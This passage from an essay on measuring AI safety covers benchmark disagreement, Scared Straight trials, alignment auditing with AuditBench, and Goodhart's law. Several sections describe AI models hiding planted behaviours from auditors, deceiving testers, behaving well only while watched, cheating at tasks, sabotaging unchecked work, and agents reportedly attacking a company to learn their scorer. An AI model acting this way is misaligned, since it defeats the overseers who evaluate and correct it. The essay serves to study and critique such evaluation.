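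Pass rates also leave out how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by the share of real conversations that involve such requests. They illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, which refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. Its failure rate was about seven times as high for sexual content, and requests for sexual content were also over a hundred times as common in a large collection of real chats. Multiplying the two gives about 11 failures per million queries for self-harm and about 9,000 for sexual content. (The second figure is recalculated from their inputs because their printed result doesn't follow from their formula.) These numbers estimate exposure but leave out severity, and one bad answer about self-harm may do more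 damage than a great many sexual stories.

The harm a model could do also depends on how many people use it. In a trial benchmark on the mental health of American teenagers, Yu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time in scenarios about suicide attempts. But they estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol's potential harm was about 14 times as large, mostly because they assumed that far more teenagers use ChatGPT. A parent choosing between the models should care about the failure rate, while a regulator deciding which company to inspect first has good reason to look at the estimated total. That total depends on several rough assumptions, and the AI judge that graded the answers agreed exactly with an expert on only 77% of 30 samples.

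### Whether different safety tests rank models alike

Benchmarks that measure the same kind of safety well should rank models in roughly the same order. Desai and colleagues checked this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 for safety and 17 for capability. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to test, such as bias, refusal or reasoning. They dropped eight, either because the models' scores were nearly the same or because formatting problems had distorted the results, and calculated the rank correlation between every pair of the remaining 48.

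Benchmarks for the same safety concept often agreed poorly. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many pairs of benchmarks had correlations near or below zero. Capability benchmarks agreed more consistently, but the reasoning tests agreed with the knowledge tests about as well as with one another. The general pattern held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

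Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as testing the same concept. One multiple-choice refusal test ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal tests in which an AI judge grades free answers. A funder who sees two safety scores rise together should therefore check whether both came from an AI judge, since the agreement may reflect the grading method more than the models' behaviour.

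Wang and colleagues asked more narrowly whether a developer choosing a model for an agent could use one safety benchmark in place of another. They ran four benchmarks, including AgentHarm, on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, and R-Judge tests whether a model can judge if agents' recorded actions were safe. Only five models completed AgentDojo, but 18 completed the other three, and a different model ranked first on each of those three.

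| Model | AgentHarm safety | InjecAgent robustness | R-Judge, harmless records recognised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.89 (1st) | 0.32 (17th) | 0.04 (18th) |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.42 (13th) | 0.94 (1st) | 0.79 (6th) |
| o3-mini | 0.77 (4th) | 0.87 (joint 6th) | 0.97 (1st) |

Llama-3.1-8B is a small model, and its first place on AgentHarm may partly reflect limited ability. The benchmark's score depends on how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails counts as safe. That apparent safety might disappear if a developer gave the agent better tools.

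R-Judge's main score, F1, has a more basic defect, which is that a program can score well by calling every record unsafe. F1 combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). In the version that Wang and colleagues used, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1. Its F1 is 2 × 0.527 × 1 ÷ (0.527 + 1) ≈ 0.69. That beats five of the 21 models with valid results, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. The model o3-mini recognised 97% of the safe records, yet scored only 0.702. The defect is easy to fix by using balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, which gives the program 0.5, the same as guessing.

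### Do safety scores just follow capability?

The worry that safety scores follow general capability goes back to *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which found that many safety benchmarks ranked models in much the same order as a general capability score did. If safety scores rise with capability, a developer could train a larger model for commercial reasons and report its higher safety scores as progress on safety.

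The later studies support this only for some benchmarks. Desai and colleagues found that tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with each other. But tests of over-refusal, the tendency to reject harmless requests, didn't fit this pattern. Models that did better on refusal tests tended to do worse on over-refusal tests, so the two sets of tests measure something besides capability.

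Wang and colleagues combined scores on two knowledge tests and compared them with models' behaviour on other tasks. Models that knew more did better at multi-step customer service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but behaved worse in fictional scenarios that gave them a chance to blackmail someone or leak information (−0.44 across 21 models). The second correlation weakened to −0.16 in a larger set of 40 models, so it would be unwise to build a theory on it. Together, the results show how much the relation between capability and safety depends on the kind of safety and on the models in the sample.

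A safety test can still be useful if its scores correlate with capability. A more capable model may really be safer in some ways, because it misreads fewer instructions. But it's a mistake to credit a safety project with an improvement that greater capability would have brought anyway. A funder can check for this by comparing models of similar capability with and without the project's safeguard.

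### What low agreement can mean

Safety benchmarks can agree poorly without any of them being bad, because safety may have several dimensions. A model can reliably refuse dangerous requests but still follow hidden instructions. Desai and colleagues make this point about their own results, and compare such measures with the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies. The score adds up ratings of five signs, including heart rate and muscle tone, that need not correlate with one another. It is useful because a problem with any of the signs matters. A set of AI safety tests could work in the same way, as long as nobody substitutes one test for the whole set.

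Noise also lowers the correlation between tests. The highest correlation two tests can usually show is the square root of the product of their reliabilities, where reliability means how closely a test agrees with itself when repeated. If both have a reliability of 0.7, two tests of exactly the same thing will correlate at only about 0.7. Small samples can also produce misleading correlations. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between AgentHarm and R-Judge's measure of harmless records recognised, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from those 18, a quarter of the groups gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

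More importantly, none of these studies compared benchmark scores with actual harm. They can show that two tests disagree, or that a scoring rule rewards a useless answer, but not which test best predicts injuries or successful attacks. Grounding a benchmark in an accepted framework doesn't show this either, since the count of extra heartbeats was also grounded in accepted medical practice.

### The case for using imperfect scores

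A poor measure can still identify the worst performers. Gray Swan, an AI security company, publishes the results of safety tests on frontier models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which had 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models in December 2026. The company writes the tests and keeps the items private so they do not end up in training data. Anyone can compare developers' models on the same test without relying on the figures each developer chooses to publish.

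Some of the differences are large. On a test of how often agents cheat at ordinary tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Even if the scenarios are somewhat artificial, Google's customers can ask the company specifically about a gap that wide. A public ranking may also make it harder for a company to neglect a problem that its rivals have largely fixed. The tracker contains no evidence yet that developers have improved their models in response, and any that do respond might produce models that pass the tests but are no safer.

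Bad scores are usually more informative than good ones. A successful attack in a test shows that a model's biological safeguards can fail, but if every attack in the test fails, others may still succeed with a method nobody tried. Gray Swan reports a 2.9% chance that a single attack gets past GPT-6.2 Astra's biological safeguards, and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. If repeated attacks were independent, an attacker would need about 24 attempts for an even chance of at least one success against Astra, and about 11 against Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, and a company may ban the user well before then. Still, the calculation suggests that a safeguard can stop nearly every individual attempt and only delay a patient attacker.

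How much a score helps someone choose a model depends on its correlation with real safety. Suppose this correlation is 0.3 across 20 models and both quantities follow a bell curve. The best-scoring model will, on average, score about 1.87 standard deviations above average, where a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average. Its expected real safety is only 0.3 × 1.87 ≈ 0.56 standard deviations above average. The rest of its lead comes from luck and other qualities that the test rewards. There is a 28% chance that the best-scoring model is less safe than the average one.

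| Correlation between score and real safety | Expected real safety of the best-scoring model, in standard deviations above average | Chance that it is less safe than average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 28% |
| 0.6 | 1.12 | About 10% |
| 0.9 | 1.68 | Under 1% |

Even at a correlation of 0.3, the score is worth having if it costs little. By the same reasoning, the worst-scoring model is about 0.56 standard deviations less safe than average, so picking the best scorer over the worst gains about 1.1 standard deviations of real safety. But it is a mistake to pay a high price for the top model because its score looks exceptional. Nobody knows the true correlation for any current AI safety benchmark, because nobody can observe real safety directly, so it makes sense to try several values and see whether the choice changes.

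This arithmetic applies to choosing among existing models. It doesn't show that raising a model's score will make the model correspondingly safer, or safer at all. For common harms, a developer can test this directly. For example, it could introduce a safeguard against scams for a random half of its users and compare how many people report losing money to scammers who used the model with and without it. Such a trial would come close to the standard for validating a surrogate endpoint in medicine.

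Nobody can run that trial for rare catastrophes, but researchers can measure something closer to the harm. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined tests of whether 2025 AI models could help people make biological weapons. The tests arguably missed physical bottlenecks, such as the difficulty of laboratory work, that lead sceptics to doubt the danger. Epoch AI thought that answering the sceptics would probably take physical uplift studies, which compare what people can do in a laboratory with and without help from an AI model. Such a study costs far more than a set of questions and would still use a harmless task in place of a weapon, but it would test some of the steps that the questions leave out.

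Epoch AI concluded that the existing tests weren't strong evidence that AI models could enable amateurs to develop bioweapons. The tests did make the danger plausible, and Epoch AI thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating stricter safeguards. A test with low validity was enough for that decision because wrongly adding a safeguard does much less harm than wrongly leaving one out. The same test would have been a poor reason to remove existing safeguards.

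## Judging whether feedback is good enough to learn from

In the 1970s, inmates serving life sentences at a New Jersey prison began a programme that brought in teenagers who were in trouble, or seemed likely to be, and tried to frighten them out of crime with stories of rape and murder. A 1979 television documentary about it, "Scared Straight", reported that 16 of 17 delinquents stayed law-abiding for three months after their visit. More than 30 other places in the United States soon copied the programme. The visits were cheap (a version in Maryland cost less than a dollar per participant), and they gave prisoners a way to do some good.

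Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues (2013), in *Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency*, collected nine trials of prison visits for young people. In each trial, researchers assigned participants to visit a prison or not, at random or by a similar method. Seven trials had usable figures on reoffending in each group. Combined, they gave an odds ratio of 1.68 for reoffending after a visit compared with no visit, with a 95% interval of 1.20 to 2.36. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 30% of teenagers would reoffend without a visit, an odds ratio of 1.68 means that about 42% would reoffend after one.

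| Trial | Reoffended after a visit | Reoffended without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Michigan, 1967 | 43% | 17% |
| Illinois, 1979 | 17% | 12% |
| Virginia, 1981 | 41% | 39% |
| Texas, 1981 (visit without counselling) | 36% | 28% |
| New Jersey, 1982 | 41% | 11% |
| California, 1983 | 81% | 67% |

The trials measured different outcomes, such as arrests, court cases or contact with the police, so the rows can't be compared with one another. But in every row, the teenagers who stayed away did better.

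The documentary had no comparison group. In the New Jersey trial, 89% of the teenagers who never visited the prison had no new offence in six months. Some of them had no record of delinquency, so the comparison with the film is rough, but most of the film's 94% could easily have been teenagers who would have stayed out of trouble anyway.

The people closest to the programmes had reason to believe in them. In Illinois, the participants, their parents and their teachers unanimously supported the visits, and the inmates were enthusiastic. In California, the visitors did better than the others on all eight measures of attitude, but more of them were later arrested. Staff who talked to a teenager after a visit could see the change in attitude but not an arrest ten months later, much less how many arrests there would have been without the visit.

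More experience would not have helped much. Researchers need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 42%. The largest of the nine trials had 227 people in total, so most were inconclusive on their own.

The size of the harm is uncertain. In the New Jersey trial, which had the worst result, three of the eleven agencies that referred teenagers did not assign them correctly. Without that trial, the odds ratio falls to 1.47 (1.03 to 2.11). *Effects of Awareness Programs on Juvenile Delinquency* (van der Put, Boekhout van Solinge and colleagues, 2021) combined 13 studies, including some without random assignment and some of ex-prisoners who visited schools. It averaged offending together with attitudes and other risk factors and found no significant overall effect, although antisocial attitudes improved. So the visits fairly clearly don't prevent crime,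 and they probably cause it, though that is less certain.

The trials also don't explain why the visits might do harm. Petrosino and colleagues initially suspected that harsh presentations backfired, but one of the worst results came from the 1967 Michigan programme, which was just a tour of a reformatory. Officials could learn from the trials that they should stop the visits, but not what to do instead. When the bad results came out in California, officials ended the evaluation and kept the programme.

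### Kind and wicked environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth called domains "kind" when experience in them teaches people something and "wicked" when it only makes them confident. *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) explains that feedback is accurate and reliable in a kind domain, and missing or biased in a wicked one. Meteorologists work in a kind domain, since they learn the next day whether it rained as they forecast. Hogarth's best-known example of a wicked domain is a New York doctor who was famous for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues with unwashed hands, so he probably infected them himself, and each correct prediction made him surer of his skill.

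Hogarth and two co-authors later described the distinction by comparing the setting where people gather information with the setting where they apply it. The environment is kind if the two match closely. The Amazon engineer Marc Brooker drew on this idea in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety* (2019) and concluded that engineers must build kind systems. For AI, the two settings are often a test and the real world, so this version of the definition covers cases where test results are quick and accurate but the test doesn't closely match the real world.

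In 2009, Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied how experienced people make good decisions under pressure, wrote a paper on when to trust an expert's intuition. According to *Predictive judgment, continuity baselines, and earned deference in elite sport selection*, they concluded that intuition is most reliable where feedback is rapid, accurate, repeated and unambiguous. They also warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the expert is right.

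A funder can use the quality of people's feedback to decide whose hunches to fund. Someone who has spent two years trying to get past models' safeguards has made thousands of attempts and seen immediately whether each one worked, so her guess about which safeguard will fail next deserves considerable weight. She may feel just as sure about whether a treaty would slow down frontier developers, but her guess about that deserves much less weight, as does almost anyone's, because such treaties are rare and their effects are hard to separate from everything else that happens.

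### Should alignment research have a number to raise?

Alignment researchers often can't tell whether their work is succeeding, as the Anthropic researcher Sam Marks complained in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (2025). He contrasted them with researchers who design model architectures, who can measure how accurately a model predicts text, and those who make AI systems run faster, who can time them. These measures are imperfect, but researchers in both fields agree that improving them is usually progress.

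Marks thought the lack of such a measure caused four problems. The field is hard to grow, because newcomers don't know what to work on. Nobody can tell which lines of research are working, so people argue about it. People in the field defer to a few prominent researchers, who may be wrong and who disagree with one another. And researchers can't tell whether their own project is going well until they publish it and see how others receive it.

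Marks limited his remedy to alignment auditing, in which an investigator examines a model for hidden or unintended behaviour. Researchers would train models with known flaws, set an AI agent to investigate them, and count how often the agent found the flaw. Auditing researchers' job would then be to build tools that raise the agent's success rate. For example, some researchers develop methods for finding how two models differ, and usually check a method by applying it to some models and seeing whether the results look right. Under his proposal, they would give the method to an auditing agent and see whether the agent more often discovers, say, that a model trained on insecure code has begun to misbehave in other ways.

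He did not claim that the measure was ready. There was only one good test model for open-ended audits. It had taken 8 to 12 months of full-time work to build, and his team had used it both to develop and to test their agent. He also worried about methods that work only on artificial flaws. One of his suggestions was to test agents on models whose faults people discovered after release, such as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users.

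In the comments on Marks's post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to almost all of this. He thinks that bad metrics are worse than none because they mislead people, and that the available metrics will be bad in a field as confused as alignment. The bigger a scientific advance, the harder it is to predict which problems it will solve. Someone who could have listed the puzzles Darwin's theory would settle would already have had most of the theory. Ngo argued that if physicists had chosen a number to improve just after Galileo, they would have missed most of what came later, since nobody knew which numbers mattered.

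He also saw the four drawbacks Marks described as signs of a healthy field. He thought newcomers should be unsure what to work on, because the field is confusing and more confidence would make their research worse. In his view, a good scientist judges an idea by how well it predicts what happens, whether or not colleagues have agreed on a score.

Marks replied that he too thinks bad metrics are worse than none, but he was proposing a particular metric, developed after a lot of work on auditing, and Ngo had not said what was wrong with it. He added that Ngo's argument from the history of science would count against setting researchers any concrete problem, even one without a metric. Solving a problem nobody else can solve is also a good way to show that an insight is real. Atomic physicists did this in 1945, when they produced a far bigger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have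 thought possible.

Marks seems right that a general case against metrics can't settle whether this one is any good. But other commenters raised more specific versions of Ngo's worry. One said that even if audits found the planted flaw every time, she would hesitate to conclude that a new model that passed was aligned, partly because it might be exploiting the auditors' blind spots. Another expected the test models to differ too much from the dangerous ones. Current models are bad at keeping secrets, so auditors do well by simply talking to them in many different ways, but he didn't expect that to work on the systems that worried him most. Both objections are about whether the tools that do best on planted flaws would also do best on real ones, and researchers can at least begin to check that.

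### What AuditBench found

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), including Marks, built much of what he had asked for. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, quietly opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. They implanted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on invented documents, and then trained the models not to confess. Before the training against confessing, the models trained on documents admitted their behaviour in reply to about half of the test prompts. After the more effective kind of that training, they did so about 2% of the time.

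An AI agent then investigated each model. It could always chat with the model, and the researchers gave it various extra tools across 13 set-ups. They ran each combination of model and set-up 16 times, for a total of 11,648 investigations, far more than human auditors could have done. At the end of each investigation, the agent could make up to ten guesses, and another AI model judged whether any was right.

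With chat alone, the agent succeeded about 37% of the time. The best tools raised this above 50%. They used a second AI model to write a wide variety of prompts, ran them all on the suspect model and gave the agent the results. One suspect gave glowing feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. An agent that only chatted with it usually had no reason to mention Anthropic. But when a tool had the suspect invent user messages, some began with a claim to be an Anthropic researcher, and the replies to those revealed the behaviour.

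Interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, did less well overall but sometimes helped a lot. In one group of models, an agent never discovered the opposition to AI regulation with chat alone, but did so 88% of the time with the best interpretability tool. This fits a comment on Marks's post that an auditing method tends to find a particular flaw either almost always or almost never. If so, the average success rate is a poor summary, and a funder should look for tools that expose flaws no other tool can find.

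Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent, by asking whether a tool's output contained enough information to identify the hidden behaviour. Tools that passed this test often failed to help the agent, and this is the result that most supports Marks. Agents would use a good tool five or ten times and then go back to chatting. Some tools produced signs of misbehaviour that wasn't there, and agents followed these false leads. Agents also sometimes saw the hidden behaviour itself and took it for an accident. A researcher who tested her tool only in isolation could easily have missed these failures, because her feedback would have been quick, accurate and repeated but would not have measured whether the tool helped an agent.

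AuditBench still can't resolve the doubts about planted flaws. Its results are what we would expect if the sceptical commenter were right, because the most successful tools got a model to reveal its hidden behaviour in conversation. If future models get better at keeping secrets, interpretability tools might work better than these. Agents also found behaviours much more easily in models trained on documents than in models trained on conversations, so the success rate depends partly on the mixture of models the researchers chose. Nobody knows which kind a real hidden flaw would resemble. The allowance of ten guesses is also generous, because a human who received ten suspicions would still have to work out which one was true.

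### Looking where the light is

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks most of his field acts like a drunk man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there, not because he dropped them there. Wentworth's explanation doesn't require anyone to be lazy or dishonest.

Imagine two researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice works on a core problem in alignment, such as how to get a model to report what it knows when nobody can check the answer. After some months she understands why the problem is hard but has made no progress, so she moves to another field. Bob picks a problem he can make progress on. He publishes results, wins grants and trains students, who choose similar problems. After a few years the field is mostly people like Bob, and he has plenty of evidence that his kind of work succeeds.

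The process also distorts the evidence that later decisions depend on. *Predictive judgment, continuity baselines, and earned deference in elite sport selection* describes the same problem in sport. Selected athletes get coaching, funding and competition, while rejected athletes lose the chance to show that the selectors were wrong. A funder who pays for only one of two research programmes for five years and then compares their records faces much the same problem.

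One reply to Wentworth is that critics are bad at recognising the hard part of a problem in advance. For years, some experts on language dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matchers that avoided the real problem of understanding. Making the networks larger looked like an unoriginal way to get better scores, but it turned out to matter enormously. Wentworth could be making the same mistake about current alignment work. The warning is fair, but the people in that example were building capable systems and could see whether they worked. Someone who makes a model appear safer may not find out for years whether it is actually safer.

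Another reply is that Alice may have given up too early. A theoretical objection to a method often rules out only a perfect solution and leaves room for a messy one that is good enough. Bob's toy results might be the start of a messy solution like that. Theorists' long chains of abstract reasoning also tend to go wrong when they aren't regularly checked against facts. A mathematician can spend ten years on a theory of agents without finding out that it applies to no actual AI system. So moving money from Bob to people who never get any feedback isn't obviously an improvement.

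Wentworth's argument is most convincing as a reason to give less weight to steady results. Such results show that a line of research is tractable, which everyone knew when they chose it, but they are little evidence that it bears on the danger. He makes a partial exception for interpretability, which he thinks could reach the core problems if it had much more time. Yet a funder who went only by the average scores in AuditBench would move money away from interpretability and towards tools that write more prompts.

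### Four ways for a good result to mislead

In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022), Holden Karnofsky says he wishes AI safety were more like car safety, where a test crash is a good guide to what would happen in a real one. If engineers miss a problem, a few accidents follow and the company recalls the cars. He gives four reasons why a successful test of an AI system may be a less reliable guide to how the system will behave in real use.

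He names one after Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean until investigators found that he had hidden his doping well. Suppose developers change how they train a model and then catch it deceiving them less often. The model may have become more honest, better at deception, or better at judging when it might get caught.

An AI system may behave well only while people can shut it down or retrain it. In *King Lear*, the daughters who flatter the king while he has power turn on him once he has given them his kingdom. Karnofsky also compares the problem with Volkswagen, which programmed its engines to limit pollution only during laboratory tests. He guesses that regulators caught the company by testing cars on the road and by working out how the cheating software operated. Nobody can safely test an AI system by giving it a real opportunity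 to take control, and people understand the inside of an AI model much less well than they understand an engine.

The "lab mice problem" is that researchers had to study deception and manipulation in systems too weak to do much of either. The problem has eased since Karnofsky wrote about it. He asked for models that researchers deliberately train to show early versions of such behaviour, and AuditBench has 56 of them. The models that broke into outside companies during tests in 2026 did so without such training. But a serious part of the problem remains, because methods that work on these models may fail on more capable ones.

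Karnofsky's last reason is that AI systems might one day be so far beyond people that preparing for them is like preparing for first contact with extraterrestrials. The AI systems might coordinate so well that using one to supervise another would be hopeless, or reason with concepts that no human could learn. He isn't confident that this will happen. If it does, safeguards that had worked for years could fail without any sign.

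In Hogarth's terms, the Armstrong problem makes feedback biased, and the other three are mismatches between the setting where people learn and the setting where they use what they learned. Better measurement can help with the bias. Interpretability might reveal deception that doesn't show in a model's behaviour, and unannounced checks make it harder for a model to cheat only when it won't be caught. But more precise tests of today's systems can't remove a mismatch with a situation that doesn't exist yet. Applying today's results to future systems requires an argument that is partly theoretical.

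### Will automation widen the gap?

AI systems already do some alignment research, as the investigations in AuditBench show, and they may soon do much more of it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has analysed which parts they would take over first. A kind of work is much easier to automate when developers can evaluate it. They can train a model directly on the evaluation, or try different approaches and keep the ones that do better. When they can't evaluate the work, they may get a model that cheats, tells them what they want to hear, or produces output they don't know how to judge.

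Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work has a number to improve, such as how often a model cheats on its tasks. Much of the rest resembles ordinary science. A biologist has no single number for judging whether an experiment was worthwhile, but other scientists can repeat it, test its predictions and usually come to agree. Carlsmith calls work with neither kind of check conceptual research. In alignment, it includes describing how a disaster might come about, deciding on an overall strategy, and arguing that a system is safe enough to use. People evaluate such work by thinking and arguing about it, and the persistent disagreements in philosophy and politics suggest that they don't do this very well.

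If AI sped up only the measurable work, the remaining work would limit how much time a project could save. Suppose a safety project needs six months of experiments followed by six months of conceptual work. If AI makes the experiments ten times as fast, the project takes 6.6 months instead of 12, and conceptual work takes up 91% of that time. Making the experiments a hundred times as fast saves only about another two weeks. AuditBench already shows some of this pattern. Agents carried out thousands of investigations, but people chose the 14 behaviours, and people will have to judge whether those behaviours resemble the ones to worry about.

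Carlsmith is more hopeful than this suggests. He thinks automated experimenters could greatly improve the evaluation of conceptual work. For example, they could run many studies on whether AI assistance helps people judge difficult arguments, or work out from a model's internal activity whether it is trying to mislead. When people can't check an answer directly, they can still ask whether the process that produced it deserves trust, much as a patient relies on a doctor's training and record. He adds that AI models are already decent at philosophy, and that conceptual work might be easier to automate in one respect, because it doesn't require waiting for experiments.

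He also expects companies to work hard on evaluation for commercial reasons, because they want AI to produce business strategies and cancer treatments, which are hard to judge too. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build AI systems that match the best human alignment researchers without relying on major conceptual advances they can't test.

These are reasons to think the gap could close, but they depend on trust carrying over from work people can check to work they can't. A model that reliably designs good experiments might still write a flattering, mistaken argument that its successor is safe. A deliberately deceptive model could behave well wherever people were able to check and sabotage the work they couldn't. Carlsmith treats that possibility as a serious way for the whole plan to fail. Until there is evidence that the trust carries over, it would be rash to assume that people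 can leave the conceptual work to AI, or that a surge of measurable results means work that is harder to measure is keeping up.

### Four questions to ask about feedback

Before relying on trial and error, one can ask how soon and how often results come back, how accurate they are, and whether people could survive one failure.

| Work | How soon? | How often? | How truthfully? | Is one failure survivable? |
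| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing a classifier on dangerous requests | Within days | Thousands of requests | Partly, since real attackers may ask differently | Yes in a test, perhaps not in use |
| Taking teenagers to visit a prison | Months | A few dozen teenagers at a time | No, unless there is a control group | Yes, though some people suffer for it |
| Improving auditing tools on planted flaws | Quickly | Thousands of runs | Yes for planted flaws, unknown for real ones | Yes |
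| Requiring safety tests before release | A year or more | A few releases a year | Partly, since much else changes too | Usually |
| Giving a very capable AI system control of vital services | Perhaps too late | Perhaps once | Doubtful | Perhaps not |

Feedback should first of all be truthful, because untruthful feedback does more harm when it is fast and frequent. The prison programmes kept receiving encouraging letters and seeing attitudes change, and each letter or change made it harder to believe that the visits had failed. A control group would have exposed the bias. One way to check a test of AI models is to plant a known failure without telling the testers and see whether they report it. If they don't, their finding no failures in another model is weak evidence that it has none.

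The rarer a failure is, the more often results need to come back. If a system passes n independent tests without failing, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 300 clean tests, it might still fail 1% of the time. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million clean tests, all of which have to resemble real use. The case for a safeguard against a rare catastrophe therefore can't rest on a clean record and needs other support, such as an understanding of how the safeguard works.

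Slow feedback is easier to tolerate when people can safely wait for it and reverse the decision, as they can with a reporting rule on a two-year trial. They can do neither if the first failure could be impossible to recover from, so they have to learn from smaller failures that share a cause with the one they fear. They have to look for these failures deliberately and investigate each one as if it had done the full damage.

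## Predicting how people and models adapt to a measure

A measure that tracks a harm well may stop doing so once people gain or lose by it. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, noticed this in monetary policy and wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" when someone tries to use it for control. For example, a central bank might see that inflation follows growth in the money supply and try to control inflation by limiting that growth. The link might then weaken because banks and borrowers find other ways to lend and borrow.

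Setting a target can reduce a harm even if it weakens the link between the measure and the harm. Someone judging an intervention needs to predict how much that link will weaken, and whether the people or models under pressure to meet the target will still reduce the harm. People often quote Goodhart's law in a stronger form, that a measure which becomes a target is no longer a good measure, but if that were always true, nobody could improve anything by setting a target.

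### Four ways for the link to break

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. The mildest, regressional Goodhart, affects every imperfect measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing a basketball team by height alone. Tall people are better at basketball on average, but the tallest candidate is seldom the best player. The remedy is to expect less from a top scorer than one would predict by taking the score at face value.

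That remedy can fail if the measure is occasionally far off. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a score as true quality plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the Goodhart effect is weak. But if extreme errors are more common than extreme quality, the highest scores can correspond to lower quality.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 safeguards whose true quality follows a bell curve. The scores are exactly right, except that a bug adds ten standard deviations to ten of them at random. The top 200 scorers are, on average, about 1.35 standard deviations better than a typical safeguard. Choosing only the top ten scorers gives a worse result, because they are almost certainly the ten with the bug and so are no better than a random choice.

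In extremal Goodhart, the link between a measure and its target holds over the ordinary range but breaks outside it. A wind gauge may read too low when the wind exceeds the speed it was built for, so an engineer who relies on its readings will underestimate the damage from the worst storms. *Embedded Agency* describes this as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because the change can be sharp.

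Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a measure without changing whatever made it informative. The heart drugs in CAST, for example, suppressed extra heartbeats without changing whatever had made them a sign of risk. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how this could happen with a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate a chatbot's answers. If informative answers tend to be long, the reward model may learn to favour length, and a chatbot trained to score well on it will write longer answers that are no more informative.

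Adversarial Goodhart requires someone whose goals differ from those of the people who set the measure. In a possibly untrue story about colonial India, British officials paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* says its results are unlikely to capture adversarial Goodhart, because the models it studied were too weak to manipulate their scores deliberately. In 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, apparently in large part to learn how their scorer worked.

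### Rewarding one task when another goes unmeasured

A reward can do damage even if nobody cheats. Teachers whose pay depends on their students' scores on basic skills tests may teach those skills honestly and well, but spend less time on writing and creative thinking. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) works out how large the reward should be in such cases.

A hypothetical safety researcher at an AI company puts effort t1 into improving a classifier, which the company can measure, and effort t2 into looking for new kinds of attack, which it can't. Her measured result is t1 plus luck, which has variance σ². She receives a fixed salary plus a reward of α for each unit of the measured result.

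Her effort has a personal cost C, which depends on t1 and t2. She works on the classifier until one more unit of effort costs her exactly α, and on the search for attacks until one more unit would start to be a burden. In symbols, C1 = α and C2 = 0, where the subscript 1 or 2 means the effect of a little more effort on that task. If the company raises α by a small amount Δα, both conditions must still hold after she adjusts:

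C11·Δt1 + C12·Δt2 = Δα

C12·Δt1 + C22·Δt2 = 0

The second equation gives Δt2 = −(C12/C22)·Δt1. When C12 is positive, each extra unit of measured work displaces C12/C22 units of unmeasured work. Substituting for Δt2 in the first equation gives Δt1 = Δα / (C11 − C12²/C22).

The company values her work at B, which also depends on both efforts. The total gain to her and the company is B − C − ½·r·σ²·α². The last term is what the company must pay her to accept that her income depends on luck, and r is the strength of her dislike of risk. At the best α, a small increase leaves the total gain unchanged:

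(B1 − α)·Δt1 + B2·Δt2 = r·σ²·α·Δα

Dividing by Δt1 and rearranging gives Holmstrom and Milgrom's result:

α = (B1 − B2·C12/C22) / (1 + r·σ²·(C11 − C12²/C22))

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B1 | Value to the company of one more unit of effort on the measured task | 1 |
| B2 | Value of one more unit of effort on the unmeasured task | 0.5, then 1.25 |
| C11, C22 | How quickly each task becomes more burdensome as she does more of it | 1 |
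| C12 | How much effort on one task adds to the burden of the other | 0.8 |
| r·σ² | Her dislike of risk times the variance of luck | 0.5 |

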